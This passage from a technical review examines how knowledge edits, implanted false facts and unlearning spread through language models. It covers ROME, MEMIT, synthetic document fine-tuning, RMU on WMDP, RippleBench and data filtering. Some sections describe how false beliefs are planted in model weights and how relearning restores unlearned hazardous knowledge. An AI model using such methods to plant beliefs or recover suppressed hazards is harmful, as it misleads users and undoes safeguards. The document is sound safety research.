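| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |

Standard training on the new fact greatly raised the model's score on questions it could answer by repeating the fact, and slightly lowered it on questions that required inference. Scores are low overall partly because many questions concern obscure people about whom such a small model knows little. These researchers kept such questions, whereas Cohen and colleagues removed them.

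MEND uses a second network to turn gradients into edits, and PropMEND trains that network on examples of edits together with their consequences. Its success on questions that need inference shows that a change to the weights can also update facts the edit implies, so the failure of other methods can't be due only to how the model stores facts. But PropMEND may have learned which consequences usually follow from certain kinds of edit and written them directly into the weights. Liu and colleagues also tested it on a second dataset, with well-known entities. Accuracy on implied facts was 64.0% when the relations and entities had appeared in its training, but 17.7% in the hardest test with new ones. A general ability to update whatever an edit implies should have worked better on the new relations and entities.

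More recent editing methods have not solved the problem. In *SUIT* (2025), AlphaEdit scored 21% on logical generalization for 100 edits to popular subjects, and the paper's new method, also called SUIT, scored 26%. Both scored zero on Compositionality II, the kind of question that refers to Prince as the founder of his label.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the wanted and unwanted changes that edits cause. With five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of implied facts changed to the correct new answer, and 64.7% of nearby facts that should have stayed the same were lost. The two rates are not fully comparable, because an implied fact has to change to one particular answer, while a fact that should stay the same counts as lost if it changes at all. Still, edits that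 closely followed logical connections would damage fewer of the facts they should leave alone.

### When the prompt mentions the edited subject

Edits can distort answers about other subjects if the edited name appears earlier in the prompt. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then continued "Obama was born in", the model completed it with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts".

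The CounterFact+ test adds the edited fact before each of CounterFact's questions about neighbouring subjects. For example, if a model has been edited to give English as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the prompt contains that claim followed by a question about Montesquieu's native language. The model passes if it still rates "French" as more likely than "English".

| Model | Method | CounterFact (%) | CounterFact+ (%) |
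|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning of one layer | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | None | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning of one layer | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

Part of the drop comes from the added sentence itself. Even the unedited models did worse with it, since models tend to repeat words they have just read. The gap between the edited and unedited models is more informative. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, that gap was 2 points on the original test and 38 with the added sentence.

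Here the model's answers about unlinked facts changed, but there is no evidence that those facts share storage. The edited GPT-2 XL usually gave Montesquieu's language correctly when the prompt didn't mention Darrieux, so most of the stored facts had survived. The edit probably writes its new answer so strongly at the subject's name that attention in later layers carries it into the text that follows. The ordinary CounterFact score doesn't detect this because its questions leave out the name that triggers the edit.

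### Predicting where an edit will spread

If logic is a poor guide to where edits spread, a measurement taken inside the model may be a better one. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed comparing the gradients of two facts. For an edited fact x and a related fact y, each with a question q and an answer a, they define

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

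Here P(a | q) is the probability the model gives to the answer, and ∇P is its gradient with respect to the weights. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A simple calculation shows why this might predict spread. Suppose an edit moves the weights a small step ε along the gradient for x. The probability of the answer to y then changes by about

ε × ‖∇P(a_x | q_x)‖ × ‖∇P(a_y | q_y)‖ × GradSim(x, y)

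If both gradients have length 2, ε is 0.01 and GradSim is 0.5, the probability for x rises by 0.04 and the probability for y rises by half as much, 0.02. ROME and MEMIT don't take this kind of gradient step, so the relation may not hold for them.

Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with questions from RippleEdits. The correlation between GradSim and how well implied facts updated was as high as 0.85. The points fell into two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. The gap between the clusters could produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicted little within either one. The researchers found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same, so GradSim was not a general measure of how far an edit spreads.

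Some failures show that similar gradients do not amount to a logical connection. After models were edited to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated statements were very similar, so the edit pushed both towards the same answer. Models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the gradient for the edited fact than the gradient for the correct answer, "Arabic", was.

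The third failure concerned translation. In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, edits made in one language seldom carried over to the other, and GradSim was mostly near zero. A sentence and its translation express the same fact, so logically an edit to one should change both. The result fits Sondej and Yang's finding that overlap between unlearning updates followed wording more than meaning. The model may store the fact separately in each language, or the edit may change something specific to the wording.

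Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, used activations instead of gradients. Their score, CLaRE, is the cosine similarity between two facts' residual-stream vectors at the last token of the subject's name, in one middle layer before any edit. They drew on 11,427 facts, included pairs with no logical link, and measured how far editing one fact shifted the model's output for another. Across three models and five editing methods, CLaRE's rank correlation with the shift in the original answer's log-probability was 0.70 to 0.85, compared with 0.31 to 0.60 for the gradient-based GradSim.

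These correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would do on randomly chosen facts, because Baser and colleagues selected pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, and large differences are easier to rank than small ones. The measure also counts any shift, whether it corrects an implied fact or corrupts an unlinked one. Still, the results suggest that edits spread between facts the model represents similarly, for whatever reason. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, also found that edits tended to affect facts represented similarly to the edited one, even when the two had no factual connection.

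Similarity does not guarantee a correct update either. Huang and colleagues found that implied facts updated most often when their keys were moderately close to the edited fact's key. When the keys were very close but the two facts needed different answers, the edit could work less well. Under the ROME formula, facts with nearly identical keys receive nearly the same correction, so an edit that makes "Syria" a likely answer for one fact will also make it likely for the other, even if that answer should be "Arabic". But damage to preserved facts rose steadily as their keys got closer to the edited fact's key. None of these studies experimentally varied the similarity between facts, so they show only that similarity and spread are correlated.

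### How deeply implanted facts take hold

Synthetic document fine-tuning takes a different approach. It trains a model on many documents that treat a false claim as true, such as textbook passages and news articles written by another language model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with stating the claim in the prompt. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

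They measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. It has three parts:

1. Generality: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.
2. Robustness: whether the model keeps to the fact when told to examine its answers or when another model argues against it.
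3. Internal representation: whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, labels the fact as true.

Prompting produced good generality, but the models often stopped asserting the claim under pressure. Documents did well on all three measures, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge, as does the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest, and adding edits with different wording did not reliably help.

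The small size of weight edits does not seem to explain this. Slocum and colleagues also trained on the documents using rank-one changes, the kind ROME makes. After ten passes through the documents, this training also implanted facts strongly, although it normally changes many matrices at once, while ROME changes only one. What the method trains the model to do probably matters more than how simple the change is.

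However, the documents also describe a claim's background and consequences, so some of the apparent spread was taught directly. The old knowledge can also survive, as when the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Probes could not tell some plausible false claims from true ones, but this shows only that their representations look alike, not that the model has updated everything those claims imply.

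*What happens when you train models on false facts* measured how much the effects of this training spread to related statements in two smaller Llama 3 models. For each false claim, the author wrote 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, along with their negations, and used a probe to estimate the probability that the model represents each as true. The table shows the average change in this probability after training.

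| False claim | Model size | Claim itself | Consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics varies by location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the larger model, two of the three claims took hold without raising the probability of their consequences. In the smaller model, the change spread more widely but also shifted the probabilities of unrelated statements. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but in the smaller model the average total for statements about cakes rose from 0.88 to 1.09. The consequences became more probable without a matching fall in the probability of their negations, which suggests that part of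 the change was a tendency to accept statements about cakes.

In practice, implanted facts have influenced other answers both too much and too little. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes mentioned the implanted fact in answers to distantly related questions. They reduced this by adding ordinary web text and putting a marker before each synthetic document. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports the opposite problem, in which models recalled an implanted fact when asked directly but did not change their reasoning or actions in later tests. Removing the marker was part of the fix. Whether an implanted fact influences other answers thus depends partly on how readily it comes up, not only on whether the model has stored it.

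A model can work out the consequences of a fact that is in its prompt but not in its weights. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact stated before each document. When they then put a new fact in the prompt, the model used it in causal reasoning and numerical estimates nearly as often, for most kinds of fact, as models trained on documents about that one fact. The model must have worked out those consequences from the prompt, since it had not learned them in training.

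Sutradhar and Roger also asked the models whether various things were real, including an invented mineral called orrenite. The models trained on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the model trained on thousands of facts with prompts kept most of it. Orrenite has no logical link to the implanted facts. Training on fabricated documents, with nothing in the prompt to explain them, probably also taught the models to accept invented things in general.

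## How far does unlearning damage reach, and what does it follow?

An edit tends to spread to facts that the model represents similarly to its target, whether or not they are logically related. Unlearning usually targets a whole subject, so the question is which harmless knowledge is damaged too. If the damage comes from mechanisms that the target shares with other knowledge, the losses should fall on knowledge that uses the same concepts, regardless of how the question is worded or which unlearning method is used. If the damage comes from the unlearning tools, the losses should vary with the method, its settings and its texts. If unlearning installs a block, the losses should follow whatever triggers it, such as technical vocabulary or a familiar form of question.

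Ordinary examples seldom separate these predictions. A harmless question about viruses resembles a hazardous one in subject, vocabulary and phrasing all at once.

### Losses that an average conceals

Li and colleagues reported scores for the MMLU subjects closest to their two unlearning targets, biosecurity and computer security. The figures in the table come from the first release of their paper, which used a predecessor of RMU called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). CUT pushes activations on hazardous text in a direction set by the difference between the model's activations for two prompts, one telling it that it is a novice at a topic such as bioterrorism and the other that it is an expert. RMU pushes those activations in a random direction instead.

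| Test | Zephyr 7B (%) | Yi 34B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| WMDP, computer security | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| MMLU, college biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| MMLU, computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |

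Zephyr's score on the virology section of MMLU fell by 29.5 points, to the level of guessing. Its overall MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points, and Li and colleagues' announcement described accuracy on the test as "nearly untouched". If all 57 subjects count equally, the virology loss lowers the average by just 29.5 / 57 ≈ 0.5 points.

In Zephyr, the damage stayed close to the target, since the model kept almost its whole score on college biology. The damage also depended more on a question's subject than on how dangerous it was. WMDP includes questions on chemical weapons, which Li and colleagues did not try to make the models forget. Both models lost about four points on these questions, far less than they lost on harmless virology.

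Yi, the larger model, lost more, up to 15 points in college computer science. This does not necessarily mean that its knowledge is more entangled. The setting α, which controls how strongly training protects harmless text, was 5,000 for Zephyr and only 7 for Yi. Activations may differ in scale between the two models, so it is hard to compare either the settings or the losses.

Another method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, produced the opposite pattern in Zephyr. It weakens the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. The overall MMLU score fell by 17 points, but virology fell by only 12 and computer security by 8, so the subjects nearest the targets lost less than the average subject. Whether damage concentrates near the target therefore depends partly on the method, as the imprecise-tools reading predicts.

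Li and colleagues also used RMU to make Zephyr unlearn physics, law and economics, with textbook passages as the forget sets. For each subject, they chose a closely related one that the model should have kept.

| Unlearned subject | Its score (%) | Related subject | Its score (%) | All of MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
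| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |

Guessing scores 25%, so a small drop in score can be a large share of what a model knew. Mathematics lost 5.4 of the 9.6 points it had above guessing, or 56%. Jurisprudence lost 74% and econometrics 21%. When unlearning physics, however, CUT lowered the mathematics score by only 1.1 points, although it pushed the physics score further down, to 22.2%. The test has a few hundred mathematics questions, so part of that difference could be chance, but it suggests a model can lose its physics and keep most of its mathematics. The jurisprudence score fell sharply under both methods. Jurisprudence may share more with law than mathematics does with physics, or the law textbooks may have covered it.

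An obvious remedy is to use retain texts from the same field as the target. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* tried this with Adaptive RMU, but the method had almost no effect at any layer, so protecting related knowledge also protected the target. The forget and retain texts had an average single-word overlap of 20.8% in biology and 27.5% in computer security. The result could be because the target and related knowledge share representations, or because the method tells texts apart mainly by their vocabulary.

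Averages still hide local changes when newer methods are used. *RA$^2$* (2026) describes a method designed to preserve adjacent knowledge. One of its experiments reduced the retain set from 500 passages to 25 while keeping the amount of training the same. Overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 56.0%, but two measures of the same adjacent knowledge moved in opposite directions. One rose from 41.8% to 51.8%, and the other fell from 56.3% to 48.4%.

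### The neighbours of Harry Potter

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for side effects in the original WHP model, a version of Llama 2 7B trained to continue Harry Potter passages with generic content. They tested it on five related subjects: English mythology, Dungeons & Dragons, the production of the Harry Potter films, *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*.

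The unlearned model continued 45 to 50 prompts on each subject, and GPT-4 searched the continuations for references not already in the prompt. A detail unique to the subject earned 1 point, a typical detail earned 0.2, and anything less specific earned nothing. The average score, called Familiarity, was lower than the original model's in four of the five subjects and unchanged in the fifth. The significant drops included English mythology and film production.

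These losses may reflect a change in how the model writes rather than a loss of knowledge. Familiarity scores are higher when a model brings up specific names, which the WHP model had learned to avoid. It could have carried that habit over to Tolkien's world without forgetting anything about it. The results for Harry Potter itself support this. The model's Familiarity score was 77% below the original's, yet it answered trivia questions about the books roughly as well, and did better on those that required short answers. Without similar trivia tests for the neighbouring subjects, we can't tell whether the model lost knowledge of them.

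### Damage as a function of distance

RippleBench, by Rinberg and colleagues, replaces a handful of neighbouring subjects with a scale of distance. Let U(θ, c) be the share of questions about a concept c that a model with weights θ answers correctly. If unlearning changes the weights to θ′, the loss for that concept is

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

For a target concept c, the ripple-effect function R gives the average loss at each distance x:

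R(x) = average of Δ(c′) over all concepts c′ with d(c, c′) = x

If the original model correctly answers 80% of the questions at distance 50 and the unlearned model correctly answers 72%, then R(50) is 0.08. The definition doesn't specify how to measure the distance d. Rinberg and colleagues based their measure on a search of English Wikipedia and built the test in four steps.

1. A language model names the topic behind each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. A question about how anthrax toxin forms, for example, yields the topic *Bacillus anthracis*.
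2. A search system ranks the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each topic. An article's rank is its distance from the topic, and the test samples the ranks in steps of five.
3. One language model extracts facts from each article, and another turns them into five multiple-choice questions.
4. The researchers put the questions to the original and unlearned models and compute the loss at each distance.

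The result is 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics. For influenza B, the first ten articles include other influenza viruses. Rhinoviruses appear between ranks 50 and 100, and herd immunity and DNA sequencing appear between 250 and 500. Beyond rank 500, the articles are mostly unrelated, such as lists of films.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight published versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each unlearned with a different method. At distance 1, gradient difference and TAR lowered accuracy by more than 25% relative to the original model. Representation rerouting, PB&J and a version of RMU with added adversarial training lowered it less. Accuracy generally recovered as distance grew, but some loss remained past distance 50, and with gradient difference and TAR it persisted across the whole range.

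The broad damage from gradient ascent and TAR fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that both methods amplify neurons active on all kinds of text. But the models they studied had unlearned computer security, so the link is only suggestive.

Methods also differ in how much they make a model forget. Those that caused larger losses at distance 1 tended to cause larger losses at distances 50 and 500 too, so a method's damage may reach further partly because the method is stronger. Rinberg and colleagues followed each method through eight stages of unlearning. Accuracy fell steadily under RMU, but under gradient difference it dropped sharply early on and then partly recovered. The retain texts used in gradient difference could hardly have retaught the model thousands of separate topics, so some of the early damage was probably a disruption of the model's processing rather than a loss of stored facts.

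The same rank can also mean different distances for different subjects. Wikipedia has so many articles on influenza that the one at rank 400 may still be closely related, while results for the Hadza people of Tanzania may be off the subject by rank 50. Words with several meanings also put unrelated articles near the top. The article ranked closest to the herbicide Agent Orange was about a music album of the same name, and articles on blood oranges and the color orange were among the first seven.

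The far end of the curve may also overstate how far damage spreads, because the same article can be close to one target and far from another, and Rinberg and colleagues count its loss at both distances. The test samples 200 ranks for each of at most 1,273 targets, which gives up to 254,600 places for 70,706 topics, or up to 3.6 places per topic on average. Suppose that topics far from every target lose nothing, but one in ten of the topics at distance 500 is also a near neighbour of another target and loses 20 points. The curve would then show a loss of 2 points at distance 500. This overlap could explain some of the damage past distance 50, but not the large and persistent losses from gradient difference and TAR.

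### Right answers next to the target

The unlearned models did much better on questions at distance 1 than on WMDP's own questions. Rinberg and colleagues call this "the Bomb-Next-Door" and conclude that unlearning often affects specific examples more than the concepts behind them. They suggest that current methods suppress surface forms, and that some apparent neighbours are irrelevant because words can have several meanings.

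The gap may also reflect the questions themselves. Specialists wrote the WMDP questions to test knowledge that could help with weapons, while a language model wrote RippleBench's questions from Wikipedia articles. RippleBench's questions are probably easier, so a fair comparison would use the drop from the original model's score on each test, not the final scores. RMU also normally uses Wikipedia text as its retain set, so RippleBench may test the kind of knowledge that unlearning protected best.

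RMU's forget set contains research papers and none of the WMDP questions, so models trained with RMU cannot have unlearned those questions one by one. If RMU suppresses a surface form, that form must be something the papers and questions share, such as technical vocabulary. A model that fails an expert's question about a virus but passes an ordinary one may have a trigger tied to that vocabulary, or it may have lost specialised knowledge that only the expert's question requires. Pairs of questions that test the same fact in technical and plain language would help to decide between these explanations, but RippleBench has no such pairs.

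### Near in what sense?

Some decline with distance is almost inevitable. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, prove that a change in the weights that moves the representation of one input must also move those of sufficiently similar inputs. If z_i and z_j are the representations of two inputs, Δz_i and Δz_j are their movements, and Δθ is the change in the weights, then

‖Δz_j‖ ≥ ‖Δz_i‖ − L × ‖z_j − z_i‖ × ‖Δθ‖

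The constant L limits how quickly the effect of a weight change can vary from one input to the next. If L is 2, the weight change has length 0.5, and the target moves by 2 units, then a neighbour half a unit away must move by at least 2 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 units. Beyond a distance of 2 units, the formula no longer guarantees any movement.

The result holds for any smooth model and any small change in its weights. It concerns representations, so the model may still answer a neighbouring input correctly even if that input's representation has moved. It also does not establish what makes two inputs similar, which could be a shared subject or a shared form.

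Unlearning one fact about a person does not always damage a model's knowledge of other facts about them. Dahal and colleagues tested whether models that forgot one fact about a subject, such as Einstein's Nobel Prize, kept others with no short chain of facts leading back to it, such as his birthplace. On a scale from 0 to 1, NPO scored 0.64 for forgetting in Llama 3 8B and 0.94 for keeping the other facts, while the editing method AlphaEdit scored 0.49 and 0.51. The model had scored 0.73 on the other facts before any unlearning. Forgetting alone should not have raised that score, so NPO's result probably also reflects some general effect of the training.

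### Facts with the same phrasing

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested directly whether damage follows subject or wording. They made Llama 3 8B Instruct unlearn 150 questions and answers about ten famous people, and then compared three groups of facts that it should have kept. If the model is to forget J. K. Rowling, the groups contain questions such as these:

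- Same profession: On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot?
- Associated person: What was Emma Watson's first lead role?
- Same phrasing: When was Nelson Mandela born? (The forget set asks when Rowling was born.)

To measure how similarly two questions were phrased, they replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and computed 1 − D/n, where D is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one question into the other and n is the length of the longer question. For example, "When was X born?" becomes "Where was X born?" with two changes, and the longer question has 17 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 2/17 ≈ 0.88. Questions in the same-phrasing group had to score at least 0.75, and those in the other two groups at most 0.4.

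Each group's score is the average of four measures, including word overlap with the right answer and the probability the model gave to that answer. Chang and Lee adjusted four methods to forget roughly equally well. The table shows the change in each group's score relative to its starting level when the methods used no retain data. The last two methods teach the model to give answers such as "I don't know". IDK trains on these answers directly, and DPO trains the model to prefer them to the old ones.

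| Method | Same profession (%) | Associated person (%) | Same phrasing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −42.9 | −42.3 | −51.3 |
| NPO | −42.8 | −42.8 | −51.9 |
| IDK | −73.9 | −72.1 | −77.4 |
| DPO | −70.0 | −76.0 | −82.5 |

The same-phrasing group lost most with every method, and questions that matched the forget set in both phrasing and subject lost even more. Chang and Lee conclude that phrasing drives the damage more than subject does. But the extra loss was only 3.5 to 12.5 percentage points, on top of at least 42 points in every group. No group differed from the forget set in both phrasing and subject, so these results can't show how much subject matters. Its effect would be zero if unrelated questions also lost about 42 points, but large if they lost only 10.

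The result did not clearly hold for a second model. Chang and Lee repeated the test on Llama 2 7B with TOFU's invented authors and report the same pattern, but their tabulated scores don't match it. The same-phrasing group lost less than the comparison group with gradient ascent (35% against 42%), IDK (64% against 71%) and DPO (42% against 55%), and the two were level with NPO. Each group had only 34 questions, and both were about invented authors, so the test could not separate the effect of phrasing from that of subject very well.

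Another comparison seems to give stronger evidence that damage follows phrasing rather than subject. All the forgotten facts were about people, so if subject mattered most, scores should have fallen more on questions about people than on similarly phrased questions about companies or products. But gradient ascent lowered the score by 51% for people and 84% for companies. These figures need checking because the table gives identical scores for gradient ascent and NPO in all four non-human categories. The model may also have known the companies less securely, since its score for them was already lower before unlearning.

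### Wording or kind of fact?

Questions phrased like those in the forget set usually ask for the same kind of fact too. For example, "When was J. K. Rowling born?" and "When was Nelson Mandela born?" both ask for a date of birth. Zhou and colleagues found that facts with the same relation depend on many of the same neurons. Damage to those neurons would hurt both answers, even if the wording had no effect of its own. Chang and Lee's result could therefore be evidence for shared machinery after all. Bushipaka et al. (2025) also test a phrasing group in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, and their example, the birth dates of the Renaissance humanist Benedetto Varchi and Donald Trump, has the same ambiguity.

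Rewording the test questions should help separate the effects of form and relation, because it changes the form and keeps the relation. Chang and Lee had GPT-4o write three rewordings of each question. After gradient ascent, the score on the reworded questions fell by 56% where the original had matched the forget set's phrasing and by 49% for the rest. Rewording did not restore the answers, which is hard to explain if unlearning only blocks a sentence's exact form and easier to explain if the damage follows a shared relation.

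The remaining gap in relative loss between the groups may only reflect their different starting levels. The same-phrasing group fell from 0.702 to 0.310 and the other from 0.617 to 0.313, so they ended at almost the same level. If unlearning had pushed all answers down to a common floor, the group that started higher would also have shown the greater relative loss.

Other evidence points to wording. In Sondej and Yang's comparisons, the overlap between unlearning updates followed wording more than meaning. The comparisons all involved the same relation, a country's capital, so relation alone cannot account for that overlap.

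*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found a similar effect in reverse. After unlearning, further training on harmless questions phrased like the forgotten ones brought back more of the forgotten content than training on the same topic did. The similarly phrased data also produced activations and gradients closer to those of the forgotten data. But the activations came from the last token of each text, and two questions built from one template may well end in the same word. The measurements also came from models after unlearning, and unlearning may have made phrasing matter more than it did before.

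*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) suggests that damage also follows subject. In Llama 2 7B, unlearning was harder when the retain set was closer in meaning to the data being unlearned. But texts with similar meanings often have similar wording, so this result does not separate the effect of subject from that of wording. A clean test would vary them separately. It would compare "When was X born?" with "Where was X born?", which has nearly the same wording but asks for a different fact, and with "What is X's date of birth?", which asks for the same fact in different words.

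### What the retain set protects

If damage to different neighbours has different causes, protecting one group should leave the others exposed. Chang and Lee tested this by training on one group during unlearning and then measuring all three groups. The table gives the final scores for gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the chosen retain set. The original scores were 0.73 for the same profession, 0.71 for associated people and 0.77 for the same phrasing.

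| Retain set | Same profession | Associated person | Same phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.415 | 0.411 | 0.375 |
| Same profession | 0.356 | 0.317 | 0.239 |
| Associated person | 0.459 | 0.432 | 0.287 |
| Same phrasing | 0.395 | 0.362 | 0.535 |

Retain training on similarly phrased questions protected those questions best, while retain training on associated people was better for both associated people and people in the same profession. This suggests that the damage has at least two partly separate sources. Retain training on people in the same profession did not protect even that group, perhaps because unlearning had to counteract the retain training more strongly to achieve the same forgetting.

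The separation was less clear when training penalised changes in the model's predictions on the retain set instead of training on the right answers. With gradient ascent and this penalty, the same-phrasing set gave the best results for all three groups. Averaged over the four unlearning methods, the same-phrasing set preserved performance on similarly phrased questions better than the other sets, by 14.7 percentage points with ordinary training and 7.35 with the penalty.

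The choice of retain set mattered less in *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026). Replacing closely related facts with general Wikipedia text lowered the score on neighbouring facts from 0.584 to 0.564 with one method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another. Since the model and the forget set stayed the same, the drop fits the view that the damage comes from imprecise unlearning tools, but a difference of one or two points leaves most of the damage unexplained.

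*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested several kinds of neighbour together, including questions at increasing distance in meaning and questions with similar syntax or similar words. Llama 3.2 3B models appeared to retain their knowledge when the test reused questions from the retain training. On the broader set, the same models had forgotten much more than intended. Some of a retain set's apparent success may therefore come from training on the same questions later used to measure the damage.

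## Can hazardous knowledge be kept separate during training?

All the unlearning results so far come from changing a finished model. When such a model loses ordinary virology along with hazardous virology, unlearning may have damaged something the two share. But the hazardous texts may also have taught the model some of its ordinary virology, in which case a model trained without them would lack it too. Data filtering can test this, because it removes the hazardous texts before training. Nobody alters the weights afterwards, so unlearning can't have caused any gaps in the filtered model's knowledge.

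### What a filtered model controls for

Take three models of the same size and design. One trains on everything, another trains on everything except the hazardous texts, and the last is a copy of the full model that has gone through unlearning. If A is a model's score on adjacent knowledge, the total loss splits into two parts:

A_full − A_unlearned = (A_full − A_filtered) + (A_filtered − A_unlearned)

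Suppose the full model scores 70%, the filtered one 66% and the unlearned one 55%. Of the 15 points lost with unlearning, 4 come from overlap in the data, since the hazardous texts also taught adjacent knowledge. The other 11 come from the unlearning tool or from mechanisms that the two kinds of knowledge share, and a comparison with the filtered model can't separate these causes.

If a model trained on filtered data knows the adjacent subjects well, then a network of its size can hold that knowledge without the hazardous part. A model trained on the full data may still not store the two separately, because it learned them together and may use the same mechanisms for both.

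The comparison also has to be fair in three ways. The filtered and unlearned models should have equally little knowledge of the target, as in any comparison of unlearning runs. The filter should remove exactly the texts in the unlearning method's forget set, because a filter that also removes harmless documents will exaggerate the overlap. The comparison should also account for the training budget, because researchers usually train the filtered model for as long as the full one. The filtered model therefore trains on more of the remaining texts, which can hide part of the loss.

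### Leaving out whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To filter hazardous documents out of the training data, they had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Their strong filter discarded every document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it discarded only the flagged documents that a classifier classified as hazardous, about 5% of the total.

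The filtered models scored no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when the test compared the full text of each answer instead of the letters A to D. They did somewhat better with letters, but still worse than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology. That finding doesn't cover ordinary biology, the subject most likely to suffer, and a keyword filter will inevitably discard some harmless biology.

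They also applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text, to the unfiltered model. Filtering and circuit breaking had similarly small effects on general tests, including MMLU's biology questions. In the formula, the second part of the loss was small, so there was little sign of damage from either the tool or shared mechanisms.

However, the two methods probably didn't remove the same amount of knowledge. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of hazardous-subject text, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards withstood. Circuit breaking may have done little damage because it mostly hid the knowledge.

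Filtered models could still use hazardous information they had never learned if it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Their success does not show how much biology they understood, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract.

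### Leaving out single tokens

Discarding a whole document also discards its harmless sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered only the unwanted tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the adjacent subject. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training texts. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the model's input, but it wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

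To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights and varied the share of text removed from 3% to 50%. When two models were equally bad at predicting medical text, the one trained with token filtering was better at predicting biology text. The extra damage from document filtering must therefore have come largely from removing harmless text that appeared in the same documents as medical text.

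In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering brought scores on two medical exams close to chance but also slightly lowered the biology score on MMLU. Scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not fall. The biology score may have fallen because medical text helps a model learn biology. Mistakes by the classifier, which disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, may also have contributed.

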